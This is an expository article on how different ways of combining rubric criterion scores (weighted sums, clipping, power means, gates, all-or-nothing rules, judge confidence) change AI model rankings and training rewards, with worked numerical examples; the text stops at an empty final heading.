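# How combining rubric scores into one reward changes model rankings

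## How rubric scores become a ranking

A rubric is a list of written criteria for grading a piece of work. Developers of AI systems use rubrics to grade responses to questions that have no single correct answer, such as a request for legal advice or a message from a worried patient. A grader checks each response against every criterion, and a formula combines the results into one score. Developers then rank systems by their average score over many questions and publish the rankings as benchmarks. Some also use the same scores to train new systems.

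There are several formulas for combining rubric scores, and two of them can rank the same systems differently even when the grader's verdict on every criterion is the same. Whether this happens depends on details of the arithmetic that a leaderboard does not show.

### From a prompt to a list of verdicts

A system receives a prompt, which is a question or task, and writes a response. The system may be a language model, an agent built on one, or a particular trained version of either. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of rubric. Holistic rubrics require one overall judgment, analytic rubrics score several dimensions, and atomic rubrics reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no proposition. The two benchmarks that matter most here both use yes-or-no questions.

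HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, contains 5,000 conversations about health. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) is a counterpart for finance and law, with 1,100 tasks. Each task has a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria from a practising professional. One task asks how a bank can keep its liquidity ratio above the legal minimum during a market shock, and a response earns 10 points for stating the formula for that ratio correctly. Other criteria carry negative points, so a response might lose points for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code.

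The judge is the person or language model that decides how far a response meets each criterion. PRBench uses OpenAI's o4-mini. Akyürek and colleagues chose it after comparing its verdicts with those of two experts on 101 tasks. Its agreement with the experts averaged 0.603 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.589. So the model was about as good a substitute for an expert as another expert would have been, though neither figure is close to 1.

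The judge gives a response one score per criterion. On a yes-or-no scale, each score records whether the response met the criterion. After scoring, nobody needs to look at the response again.

### The normalized weighted sum

HealthBench and PRBench share a formula. Let $w_i$ be the weight of criterion $i$, a whole number from −10 to 10 other than zero in PRBench, and let $I_i$ be 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. The score of one response is

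$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i I_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

The numerator is the sum of the points for every criterion the response meets, including penalties. The denominator is the sum of only the positive weights, which is the most any response to that prompt could earn. A perfect response scores 1, and a response whose penalties outweigh its positive points scores below 0.

Suppose a tenant asks how to leave a lease early, and the rubric has four criteria:

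| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the notice period that applies | +10 | met | +10 |
| Tells the tenant to look for a break clause | +6 | met | +6 |
| Suggests getting any agreement in writing | +4 | unmet | 0 |
| Cites the law of another jurisdiction | −8 | met | −8 |

"Met" on the last line means the judge found the error, so the response loses points. It earns 8 of 20 possible points and scores 0.40. Without the error it would have scored 0.80. A response that made the error and met no other criterion would score −0.40.

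The system's score is the mean over all $n$ prompts, with a floor at zero:

$$S = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j\right)$$

This last step, called clipping, moves any value outside a permitted range to the nearest end of that range. HealthBench's official rule clips the mean to the range from 0 to 1, but only the lower limit has any effect because no response can score above 1. Individual responses keep their negative scores, so a bad error on one prompt offsets some of the credit from others.

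Some implementations clip the score of each response instead. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), an evaluation of a medical assistant, gives pseudocode that does this. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, do the same in their open-source grading software. The response that scored −0.40 then scores 0, the same as an empty response.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains models with a similar formula, but it divides by the sum of all the weights and rewords each penalty as something good. A response gains points for avoiding misinformation, whereas HealthBench would deduct points for including it. The rewording keeps scores from exceeding 1. If the −8 in the lease rubric stayed negative, the weights would sum to 12 and a faultless response would score 20/12, or about 1.67. With the last criterion reworded as "does not cite the law of another jurisdiction"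 at +8, the weights sum to 28, and the response in the table scores 16/28, or about 0.57, instead of 0.40.

Akyürek and colleagues use the same calculation for a different reason. Their "min-normalized" score subtracts the worst total a rubric allows from the response's total, then divides by the difference between the best and worst possible totals. The lease response again scores 16/28. They use this score to compare models on a single category of criteria, where some prompts have only penalties and the ordinary formula has no positive points to divide by. They also point out that under the ordinary formula, a benchmark designer can lower every average by adding negative criteria.

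### Choices between the verdict and the leaderboard

Someone has to choose a scale for scoring each criterion before grading starts, and yes-or-no is only the simplest option. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) uses a scale on most dimensions that gives 1 for a met criterion, 0.5 for a partly met one, 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. One response from the model Baichuan-M2-32B met one of seven criteria, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored 35.71 out of 100. On a yes-or-no scale, the same response would score 14.29 if partly met criteria counted as unmet and 57.14 if they counted as met.

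There are more options when a language model is the judge, because its confidence is available as a number. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare three of them in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*: using the number as it is, converting it to a probability, and turning it into a yes or no with a threshold at zero. They note that the threshold produces many ties.

People set the weights by judging how important each criterion is. PRBench's experts first place a criterion in one of six bands, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then pick a number within that band. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking work for AI agents, allows only the weights 1, 3, 5 and 10. Gunjal and colleagues assigned theirs by hand, with 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. None of these scales follows from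 anything more basic, and it is hard to say why an essential criterion should be worth ten minor ones in one benchmark and about three in another.

The aggregation rule turns the criterion scores of one response into one number. One such rule, the weighted sum, permits compensation: a response can make up for a failed criterion by satisfying others, as the lease response did when it scored 0.40 despite citing the wrong law. *The Rules of the Game*, a May 2026 survey by Liu, Jin and colleagues, also lists the plain average and a method in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single overall score. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports results from two medical benchmarks with different rules. PhysicianBench gives credit only when a response passes every checkpoint of a case, while HealthBench Professional gives partial credit.

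Before averaging the combined scores, a developer may apply a reward map, an increasing function that reshapes each response's score. HealthBench and PRBench apply none, so a gain from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as a gain from 0.8 to 0.9. A developer who cares mostly about excellent answers, or mostly about avoiding terrible ones, could reasonably want to weight these gains differently. Clipping each response's score at zero is already a mild form of reshaping, since it removes all differences between scores below zero and leaves other scores unchanged.

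How to average over prompts is also a design choice. HealthBench counts each conversation equally, however many criteria it has. Missing a 10-point criterion therefore lowers a system's score on a prompt by 0.20 if the prompt's positive weights sum to 50, but by only 0.05 if they sum to 200. Pooling all the points across prompts before dividing would give those two criteria the same influence. Designers also have to decide how to score runs that crash or time out. *InclusionMed* counts them as failures once retries are used up.

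### Ranking responses and ranking systems

"Ranking" can mean ordering several responses to the same prompt or ordering systems by their average scores over many prompts. A scoring choice can change the order of the systems without changing the order of the responses to any prompt.

Take the lease prompt and add a second prompt whose rubric has only positive criteria, worth 10, 7 and 3 points. On the lease prompt, system A cites the wrong law and does nothing useful, while system B gives a vague reply that meets no criterion and makes no error. On the second prompt A earns 17 of the 20 points and B earns 10. Here are the scores under three of the methods described above, with identical verdicts throughout:

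| Scoring | A: lease | A: second | A: mean | B: lease | B: second | B: mean | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip the mean only | −0.40 | 0.85 | 0.225 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 | B |
| Clip each response | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 | A |
| Min-normalized | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.393 | A |

Compare the top and bottom rows. In both, B has the better response to the lease prompt and A has the better response to the second. The gap on the lease prompt, however, shrinks from 0.40 to 0.29, while the gap on the second prompt stays at 0.35, and that is enough to put A in front. Such a reversal of a pair of systems is called a flip. (Clipping each response also produces a flip, though it turns B's lead on the lease prompt into a tie along the way.)

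An increasing function cannot change which of two responses scores higher, but it can change the size of the gap, and averages over prompts depend on the size of those gaps. Two systems can therefore switch places only if each beats the other on some prompts. If one system wins on every prompt, it ranks higher under any increasing reward function.

Conversely, results on individual prompts can shift a great deal while the overall score hardly moves. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the judge's setup while keeping the prompts and answers fixed. It used 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge compares two models' answers. Only 131 of the 496 prompts with complete data had the same outcome across all 17 runs, some of which were plain repeats. Gains and losses on single prompts can cancel in the average, so a stable leaderboard is weak evidence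 that the grading of individual prompts is stable.

Researchers use a rank correlation to measure how closely two rankings agree. It runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. Kendall's tau is the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on the rank positions, so it gives more weight to one system moving a long way.

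In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five language models judge 4,000 comparisons between chatbot answers that people had already voted on, then compared each model's ranking of nine systems with the human ranking. The two judges closest to the voters each reached a tau of 0.889, which means they ordered 2 of the 36 pairs of systems differently from the voters. Two others reached 0.667, or 6 pairs, and the last reached 0.167, or 15 pairs, which is close to chance. This experiment changed the verdicts by changing the judge. Tau can also measure how the ranking changes when the verdicts stay the same and only the aggregation rule or reward map changes.

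### The same number as a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. The score is called the reward, and for a language model the behavior is usually a written response.

Liu and colleagues observe that item-by-item rubric scoring has essentially the same structure in training as in evaluation. Gunjal and colleagues used this kind of scoring to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, GPT-4o-mini judged them against the rubric, and the training algorithm updated the model from the resulting rewards. A leaderboard averages each response's score with many others, but in training each score affects the model directly, so the gaps between scores for one prompt can matter even when the order of the responses is settled. Gunjal and colleagues then tested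 their medical models on HealthBench. The variant that used the explicit weighted sum was trained with one version of the formula and graded with another.

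## Rules for combining criteria, and how they reorder systems

A weighted sum lets high scores on some criteria offset low scores on others without limit, while other rules restrict or forbid this. A system with one serious weakness can therefore rank first under one rule and last under another.

Suppose a benchmark scores three systems from 0 to 1 on accuracy, completeness and safety. A scores (0.9, 0.9, 0.3), B scores (0.7, 0.65, 0.65) and C scores (0.95, 0.6, 0.5). These are their totals under five rules with equal weights:

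| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.683 | A, C, B |
| Power mean, p = 0.5 | 0.664 | 0.666 | 0.670 | C, B, A |
| Geometric mean | 0.624 | 0.666 | 0.658 | B, C, A |
| Harmonic mean | 0.540 | 0.666 | 0.636 | B, C, A |
| Minimum | 0.300 | 0.650 | 0.500 | B, C, A |

A has the highest average but also the lowest single score, so it falls from first to last. B's three scores are nearly equal, so its total hardly changes from row to row.

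All five rules belong to one family, the power means:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The power mean with exponent p is the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n scores. As p falls toward minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) calls p the compensability exponent because strengths offset weaknesses less as p falls.

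The exponent determines how much a gain in one criterion raises the combined score compared with an equal gain in another. For system A, a small gain in safety raises the score as much as an equal gain in accuracy under the arithmetic mean, three times as much under the geometric mean and nine times as much under the harmonic mean. Under the minimum, a gain in accuracy doesn't raise the score at all.

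### The weighted mean

A weighted mean subtracts a fixed amount for each failed criterion, regardless of how the response does on the others. This makes scores easy to explain, and every improvement raises the total. But a few easy criteria can together count as much as the most important one.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured how large this effect can be by editing and rescoring an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a concrete item without analyzing it raised the weighted-sum score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

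A plain sum also ignores dependencies among criteria. If the task is to find a particular paper and its first author's email address, a response with the wrong paper can still earn points for finding an email address. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) deals with this by building a graph of the dependencies and computing an expected score from it.

Adjusting the weights may not help much. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and compared several ways of weighting them, some with the criteria in a flat list and others with them in a tree. Neither using a tree nor changing the weights consistently improved results, and the paper concludes that the design of the criteria matters more. This is only weak evidence about stricter rules, because a tree of weighted averages is still equivalent to a weighted sum, so a high score on one criterion can still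 offset a low score on another.

### Distance to an ideal profile

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, score each response by how close it comes to the best results in its group. They designed the rule for training, where a model writes eight responses to the same prompt. The calculation goes as follows:

1. A judge compares every pair of responses on every criterion. A response's score on a criterion is its win rate against the other seven, with a tie counting as half a win.
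2. The rule divides each criterion's scores by their Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of their squares) and multiplies them by the criterion's weight. The weight combines an importance rating set in advance with a statistic that favors criteria on which the responses differ and which do not duplicate other criteria.
3. The highest value on each criterion goes into an ideal profile and the lowest into an anti-ideal one.
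4. If $D_i^+$ is the distance from response $i$ to the ideal and $D_i^-$ its distance to the anti-ideal, the response scores

$$r_i = \frac{D_i^-}{D_i^+ + D_i^-}$$

In one group of eight poems, the best poem was 0.0133 from the ideal and 0.2316 from the anti-ideal, so it scored 0.946.

The distance rule squares the gaps, so one large shortfall lowers a response's score more than several small ones with the same total. Squaring also gives extra credit for one large lead over the anti-ideal, so the rule does not always favor balanced responses. In another group, a weighted average scored one response above a second, 0.670 to 0.623. With the same weights, the distance rule reversed their order, 0.607 to 0.669.

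Qwen3-8B averaged 63.02 on four benchmarks after Shen and colleagues trained it with this reward. When they replaced only the distance step with a weighted average, the score fell to 59.83.

Each system's score under this rule depends on which other systems are present, which is awkward for ranking. With equal weights, and with scores in place of win rates, the formula orders A, B and C as B (0.608), C (0.492), A (0.405). Adding two systems that each score 0 on accuracy, 0 on completeness and 0.65 on safety reverses that order to A (0.771), C (0.754), B (0.743), even though both newcomers finish last. The newcomers lower the anti-ideal to zero on accuracy and completeness, and A is now the farthest from it. This matters less in training, where the algorithm only compares responses within a group, than on a leaderboard, where adding two bad systems could change the winner.

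### Geometric and harmonic means

The geometric mean lets high scores partly compensate for low ones, but one very low score sharply reduces the result. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that generate long videos, uses it to combine scores for specification, consistency and plausibility. The profiles (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0.75, 0.05) have the same arithmetic mean, 0.6, but geometric means of 0.600 and 0.335.

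Another advantage of the geometric mean is that the units do not affect the ranking, because multiplying every system's score on one criterion by the same constant multiplies every geometric mean by the same factor. *PRISM* (2025), a study of financial document retrieval, uses a weighted geometric mean partly for this reason. With the arithmetic mean, putting safety on a scale from 0 to 2 in the example above changes the order from A, C, B to B, C, A.

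When scores are multiplied, a single zero makes the whole product zero, so implementations usually replace very low scores with a small positive floor. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organizations use AI models, needs a floor because its scaling gives the worst organization exactly zero on some metrics. It uses $10^{-9}$ and describes the effect on other scores as negligible. That is true, but the floor largely determines the result for a system with a zero.

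Fourati applied the power means to ten ability scores for GPT-5, a 2025 model that scored zero on long-term memory storage. The arithmetic mean was 58%, and the geometric mean was 16% with a floor of one millionth. The geometric mean would have been about 40% with a floor of one hundredth, and 0 with no floor. To avoid choosing a single exponent, Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24%, but this method still requires choosing the floor and the range of exponents.

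The harmonic mean is stricter. *PRISM-VLM* (2026), an unrelated benchmark for small models that process images and text, notes that it gives each criterion an effective weight proportional to $1/s^2$, where $s$ is the system's own score on that criterion, so each system is graded mostly on what it does worst. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of long-context abilities, uses the harmonic mean to keep uneven systems from ranking too high, though the choice barely changed the order of its 26 models. It illustrates the penalty with scores of 90, 90 and 30, the same profile as system A, but gives the result as 50.6 instead of the correct 54.0.

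### Groups that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a compromise for yes-or-no criteria, intended as a training reward. A language model sorts the rubric into two to five groups, and a group earns its points only if the response satisfies everything in it. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the response meets a positive criterion or avoids a penalized error, and 0 otherwise. With groups $I_1, \dots, I_K$, the score is

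$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|$$

A response can still make up for a failed group by doing well in other groups, but it can't make up for a failed criterion by meeting the others in the same group. Penalties become hard requirements because one error cancels the credit for its whole group.

A response's score can depend heavily on how the criteria are grouped. The lease response from the previous section got its first two criteria right and its last two wrong. It scores 16/28, or 0.57, if the notice period and the break clause form one group and the jurisdiction error and the written agreement form the other. Pairing the notice period with the jurisdiction error and the break clause with the written agreement puts a failure in each group, and the score drops to 0.

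Grouping removed the reward for superficial additions in the clinical experiment, so naming an item now changed the score by −0.3 points instead of +7.3. Deleting the key recommendation still lowered the score by only 0.8 points, probably because many of the answers were already failing the relevant group. The full method adds a failure clause to each group, which describes something, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group regardless of what else the response contains. With these clauses and rewritten group descriptions, the deletion lowered the score by 2.2 points.

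### Gates and critical criteria

A gate sets the score to zero if a critical criterion fails. If all the critical criteria pass, a more lenient rule combines the rest.

*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 web-research tasks, arranges its criteria in a tree. The leaves are yes-or-no checks, and each parent takes its score from its children. If $K$ is the set of critical children and $N$ the set of non-critical ones, the parent's score is

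$$s = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any child in } K \text{ scores below 1} \\ \text{mean score of } N & \text{if all of } K \text{ score 1 and } N \text{ is not empty} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

One task is to find five pieces of furniture within a budget. A system that goes over budget scores zero, while one that finds three suitable pieces within budget scores 0.6. Passing the critical checks alone earns nothing when there are non-critical children, because the average leaves out the critical checks. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several websites, uses the same formula.

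Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, object that this rule often gives no credit for real progress. Their benchmark has 120 PowerPoint tasks. In one, an agent added the requested circle to a diagram but put it in the wrong place and left a related diagram unchanged, and the Mind2Web 2 rule would have given it zero. They average the critical scores instead and subtract up to 0.3 for secondary failures:

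$$s = \max\{0,\ \bar{s}_{\text{crit}} - 0.3\,(1 - \bar{s}_{\text{non}})\}$$

These two rules can rank the same pair of responses in opposite orders. Suppose a task has five critical criteria and four secondary ones. Response X passes all five critical criteria and one secondary criterion. Response Y passes four critical criteria and all the secondary ones.

| Rule | X | Y | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
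| Mind2Web 2 | 0.25 | 0.00 | X |
| PPT-EVAL | 0.775 | 0.80 | Y |

Under the PPT-EVAL rule, failing one of five critical criteria lowers the score by 0.2, and missing three of four secondary ones lowers it by 0.225. Each critical criterion therefore counts for less as their number grows. If failing any one of them makes the work useless, a system that fails one should not rank above a system that misses only secondary criteria.

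Gandhi and colleagues tested their scoring by having people prepare two to four attempts at each of 30 tasks, completed to different degrees. The tie-adjusted Kendall's tau between the rubric scores and the intended degrees of completion was 0.77. The scoring put every attempt with no progress and 89% of the perfect ones in the right band, but only 44% of those with some progress and 62% of those with significant progress. It was least accurate on partial credit, which the new formula was meant to improve. The test evaluated the checks and the formula together, so it does not show how much the formula contributed.

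Gates can be softer than the one in Mind2Web 2. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) allows one essential criterion to score at least 0.5 but less than 1 without triggering the gate. It sets the content reward to zero if two or more score in that range, or if any scores below 0.5. The software library documented in OpenEnv's *Rubrics* lets developers set the threshold. For example, code can score zero if it passes fewer than half its tests and keep its score otherwise.

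All gates are sensitive to grading errors. One wrong verdict on a critical criterion can erase a good response's entire score, while under a weighted mean the same mistake lowers the score by only that criterion's share. Gates therefore make sense only for criteria that the judge can check reliably.

### Minimum and all-or-nothing scoring

The minimum gives a system the score of its weakest criterion. This suits cases where the worst failure limits the value of everything else, but it discards most of the information in the other scores. System A could raise its accuracy and completeness to 1.0 and its total would stay at 0.3.

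All-or-nothing scoring gives a run credit only when it meets every criterion. *ShellBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday computer tasks, uses it for rubrics that contain both correctness and safety criteria, so correct work cannot make up for a prohibited step. If the judge finds a criterion ambiguous, the run does not pass.

Requiring a response to meet every criterion is stricter when the rubric is longer. If a system meets each criterion with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it passes 60% of tasks with 10 criteria and 21% of tasks with 30. Splitting one criterion into three can lower a system's score even if its responses stay the same. The rule also gives a response that misses one criterion the same score, zero, as one that misses them all.

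Several projects therefore compute two scores. *RubricSearch* (Dai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted sum of the verdicts for partial credit and their product to identify completely correct answers. The product is 1 only if every verdict is 1. *OfficeTown* (2026) reports a weighted score alongside a pass rate that depends only on required criteria, so a response can miss optional ones and still pass.

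For yes-or-no verdicts on a single response, the geometric mean, the minimum and all-or-nothing scoring all give 1 if every verdict is 1 and 0 if any verdict is 0. The choice between them matters only for graded scores or for pass rates averaged over many responses.

A floor on each score breaks this equivalence by turning an all-or-nothing rule into one that gives partial credit. With ten criteria and a floor of 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.63 after one failure, 0.40 after two and 0.10 after five.

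### Penalties and floors at zero

Rules also differ in how they treat errors. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), in *MA-Bench*, grade military planning briefs written by language models. Useful content earns 9, 5 or 2 points and errors cost 5 or 9. As in HealthBench, the score is the total divided by the sum of the positive weights. Take a rubric with items worth +9, +5, +2 and −9:

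| Brief | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the first two items and avoids the error | 14 of 16 | 0.875 |
| Meets all three items and makes the error | 7 of 16 | 0.44 |
| Meets none and makes the error | −9 of 16 | −0.56 |

MA-Bench does not floor scores at zero. With a floor, a system would pay nothing for further errors once its score reached zero.

MA-Bench describes a −9 error as one that partial credit must not offset, but in a weighted sum, a single +9 item offsets it exactly. The brief in the middle row still gets 0.44. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues partly address this by reporting the number of critical errors separately.

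A floor can also turn a penalty into a gate. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, computes a weighted score between 0 and 1, subtracts 1 for each failed mandatory criterion and floors the result at zero. Since the weighted score can't exceed 1, a single mandatory failure brings the result to zero. If the penalty were 0.5, a response with a weighted score above 0.5 would keep a positive score after one failure. Without the floor, responses that failed a mandatory criterion could still have different scores.

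### A single score for the whole checklist

The judge can also combine the criteria itself. In what Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation, each criterion has a label such as "essential", and the judge gives the whole response one rating from 1 to 10. This method doesn't require numerical weights, and the judge can account for how criteria interact.

However, the amount of compensation is unknown and may vary between responses, and there is no record of how much each criterion contributed. Gunjal and colleagues got their strongest overall training results with this method. They describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle, but note that explicit weights are easier to interpret.

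Another test measured how often judges gave the better of two medical answers a higher rating. Judges of every size did so more often with a rubric than without one. This supports showing the judge a checklist, but it doesn't show that the judge combines the criteria better than a formula would, because the judge gave a single rating in both conditions.

### When a flip is possible

If one system scores at least as high as another on every criterion, it dominates the other. A rule that never lowers the reward when a criterion score rises cannot reverse their order, and neither can changing the weights, as long as none is negative. None of the formulas above can reverse the order, although some can turn a lead into a tie. A single overall score from a judge is not guaranteed to preserve it.

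If each system leads on at least one criterion, each can rank first under some set of weights. A small change in the weights can be enough to reverse a ranking. With equal weights, safety has a weight of 0.333 and A leads B under the arithmetic mean. If the weight of safety rises above 0.391 and the rest is split evenly, B leads. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank robustness of composite indices*, found that some rankings in the Human Development Index, a composite measure for comparing countries, survived any change in the weights, while others were fragile.

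When the criteria have equal weights, more pairs of systems keep the same order under every increasing rule. Suppose one system scores (0.9, 0.2) and another (0.1, 0.8). Neither dominates the other, but sorted from high to low the scores are (0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.1), and the first list is higher in both positions. Any increasing rule that treats the criteria alike will therefore rank the first system higher. The order of A and B can still depend on the rule, because A's two best scores are higher than B's but its worst score is not.

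### Combining before or after averaging

Dominance in average scores is not enough if the rule combines the criteria of each response before averaging over prompts. Here are two systems graded on two criteria over five prompts, with 1 for met and 0 for unmet:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
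| P, safety | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Q, accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Q, safety | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

P has the higher pass rate on both criteria. If we average each criterion over prompts before combining the criteria, P leads 0.6 to 0.4 under every power mean. But Q leads 0.4 to 0.2 if we first score each response all-or-nothing and then average, because Q's successes on the two criteria fall on the same prompts. With the arithmetic mean, the order of these steps doesn't matter as long as every prompt has the same criteria and weights.

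When each prompt has its own rubric, there may be no common criteria to average. Like HealthBench, OfficeTown scores each task separately and counts all tasks equally. *FinFIRST* (2026), a benchmark for financial search agents, reports three figures for its 123 questions and 701 criteria. One is the share of all criteria met, so questions with longer rubrics count more. Another gives each question 100 points, so every question counts equally. The third counts only questions on which the agent met every criterion.

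## Why equal weights do not give criteria equal influence

A criterion's influence on the ranking depends on its weight, which sets how much each point adds to the total, and on how many points the judge puts between a response that meets the criterion and one that does not. If the judge scores one criterion decisively and another hesitantly, the gap is larger on the first, so it has more influence even when the weights are equal.

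Fan and colleagues study this with judges that answer "yes" or "no" to each criterion. The criterion score is the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus the logarithm of the probability of "no". A positive score means that the judge leans toward "yes", and a very confident judge can produce very large scores. Let $D_k$ be the score on criterion $k$. Among the responses to a prompt, the criterion's gain is the average score of those that really meet it minus the average score of those that do not:

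$$\Delta_k = \bar D_k^{\,\text{met}} - \bar D_k^{\,\text{unmet}}$$

If meeting criterion $k$ raises its score by $\Delta_k$ on average and its set weight is $w_k$, meeting it raises the weighted sum by an average of $w_k\Delta_k$, which is the criterion's effective weight. When two criteria have equal set weights but average gains of 15 and 3, the first has five times the effective weight of the second.

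With Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the judge, gains on one dataset averaged 22.0 with a standard deviation of 9.3. Turning the scores into yes-or-no verdicts does not make the gains equal. For verdicts, the gain is the share of qualifying responses the judge accepts minus the share of non-qualifying responses it accepts. This gain averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.37, a wider spread relative to the mean. Each criterion applied to only four responses, so some of this variation is chance.

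Some benchmarks deliberately make a criterion's influence depend on the judge's confidence. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, multiplies each criterion score by the judge's reported confidence, from 0 to 1, and averages the products. A fully met criterion contributes 1 at full confidence and 0.6 at a confidence of 0.6. An unmet criterion contributes 0 at any confidence, so lower confidence can reduce a response's score but never raise it.

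### Spread and overlap

The term "effective weight" is older than language models. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, trace it to psychometric work from 1968 and 1970, which used a different formula:

$$\epsilon_k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_k x_k,\ y)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

Here $x_k$ is the score on criterion $k$ and $y$ is the weighted total. These effective weights sum to 1, and they also depend on how much the things being ranked differ. If the judge gives every response the same score on a criterion, that criterion's effective weight is zero, regardless of its assigned weight.

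Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a dean who rates staff by averaging their scores for publications, teaching and administration. If the three scores are uncorrelated, and publications have a variance of 7 while the others have a variance of 1, publications have an effective weight of 0.78 and the other two have 0.11 each. Rescaling all three to the same variance fixes this, but correlation can still make their influence unequal. If only teaching and administration are correlated, with a correlation of 0.7, they have effective weights of 0.39 each, against 0.23 for publications.

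*Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) corrects for correlation with a matrix formula that makes each variable's correlation with the total proportional to its assigned weight. This may not suit a rubric, because it could require a negative weight on a desirable criterion, and meeting that criterion would then lower the score. Paruolo and colleagues examined six published indices and found that in most cases no set of non-negative weights could give the variables their stated importance.

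Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem even when the judge makes no mistakes. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), one response explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours. A less informative response scores higher because its recommendation satisfies three criteria that are nearly the same.

### Splitting a reward difference into three parts

Fan and colleagues derive how unequal gains affect the order of two responses. The derivation has three steps, given here for $K$ equally weighted criteria.

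1. Write the score of response $i$ on criterion $k$ as $D_{ik} = a_k + \Delta_k Y_{ik} + \varepsilon_{ik}$. Here $Y_{ik}$ is 1 if the response really meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, $a_k$ is the average score of responses that do not meet it, and the residual $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is the difference between this score and the average for responses with the same true label.
2. Average over the criteria to get the reward $R_i$, and subtract the reward of another response $j$. The baselines $a_k$ cancel. Let $t_k = Y_{ik} - Y_{jk}$, which is 1 if only $i$ meets the criterion, −1 if only $j$ does, and 0 otherwise.
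3. Replace each gain $\Delta_k$ with the average gain $\bar\Delta$ plus its deviation from that average. Since the $t_k$ add up to $S_i - S_j$, the difference in the number of criteria met, the result is

$$R_i - R_j = \underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i - S_j)}{K}}_{\text{base signal } B} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)\,t_k}_{\text{gain imbalance } G} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})}_{\text{residual } E}$$

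If $i$ meets more criteria than $j$ and the average gain is positive, the base signal favors $i$. The imbalance term helps $i$ if the criteria with large gains are ones that only $i$ meets, and hurts $i$ if they are ones that only $j$ meets.

Suppose a tenant asks for advice and the rubric has three criteria. Response $i$ meets the last two and response $j$ meets only the first:

| Criterion | Average if unmet | Average if met | Gain | Score of $i$ | Score of $j$ |
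|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays under 200 words | −7 | 8 | 15 | −6 | 7 |
| Explains the notice period | −3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | −3 |
| Has a reassuring tone | −1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Mean | | | 8 | 0 | 1 |

The base signal is 8 × (2 − 1)/3, or 2.67. The gains deviate from their average by 7, −2 and −5, so the imbalance term is (−7 − 2 − 5)/3, or −4.67. The residuals add (2 + 1 + 0)/3, or 1. The three terms sum to −1, so $j$ ranks first. All six of the judge's verdicts were correct, but its confidence about the word count outweighed the two criteria that $i$ met.

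### How often the imbalance causes errors

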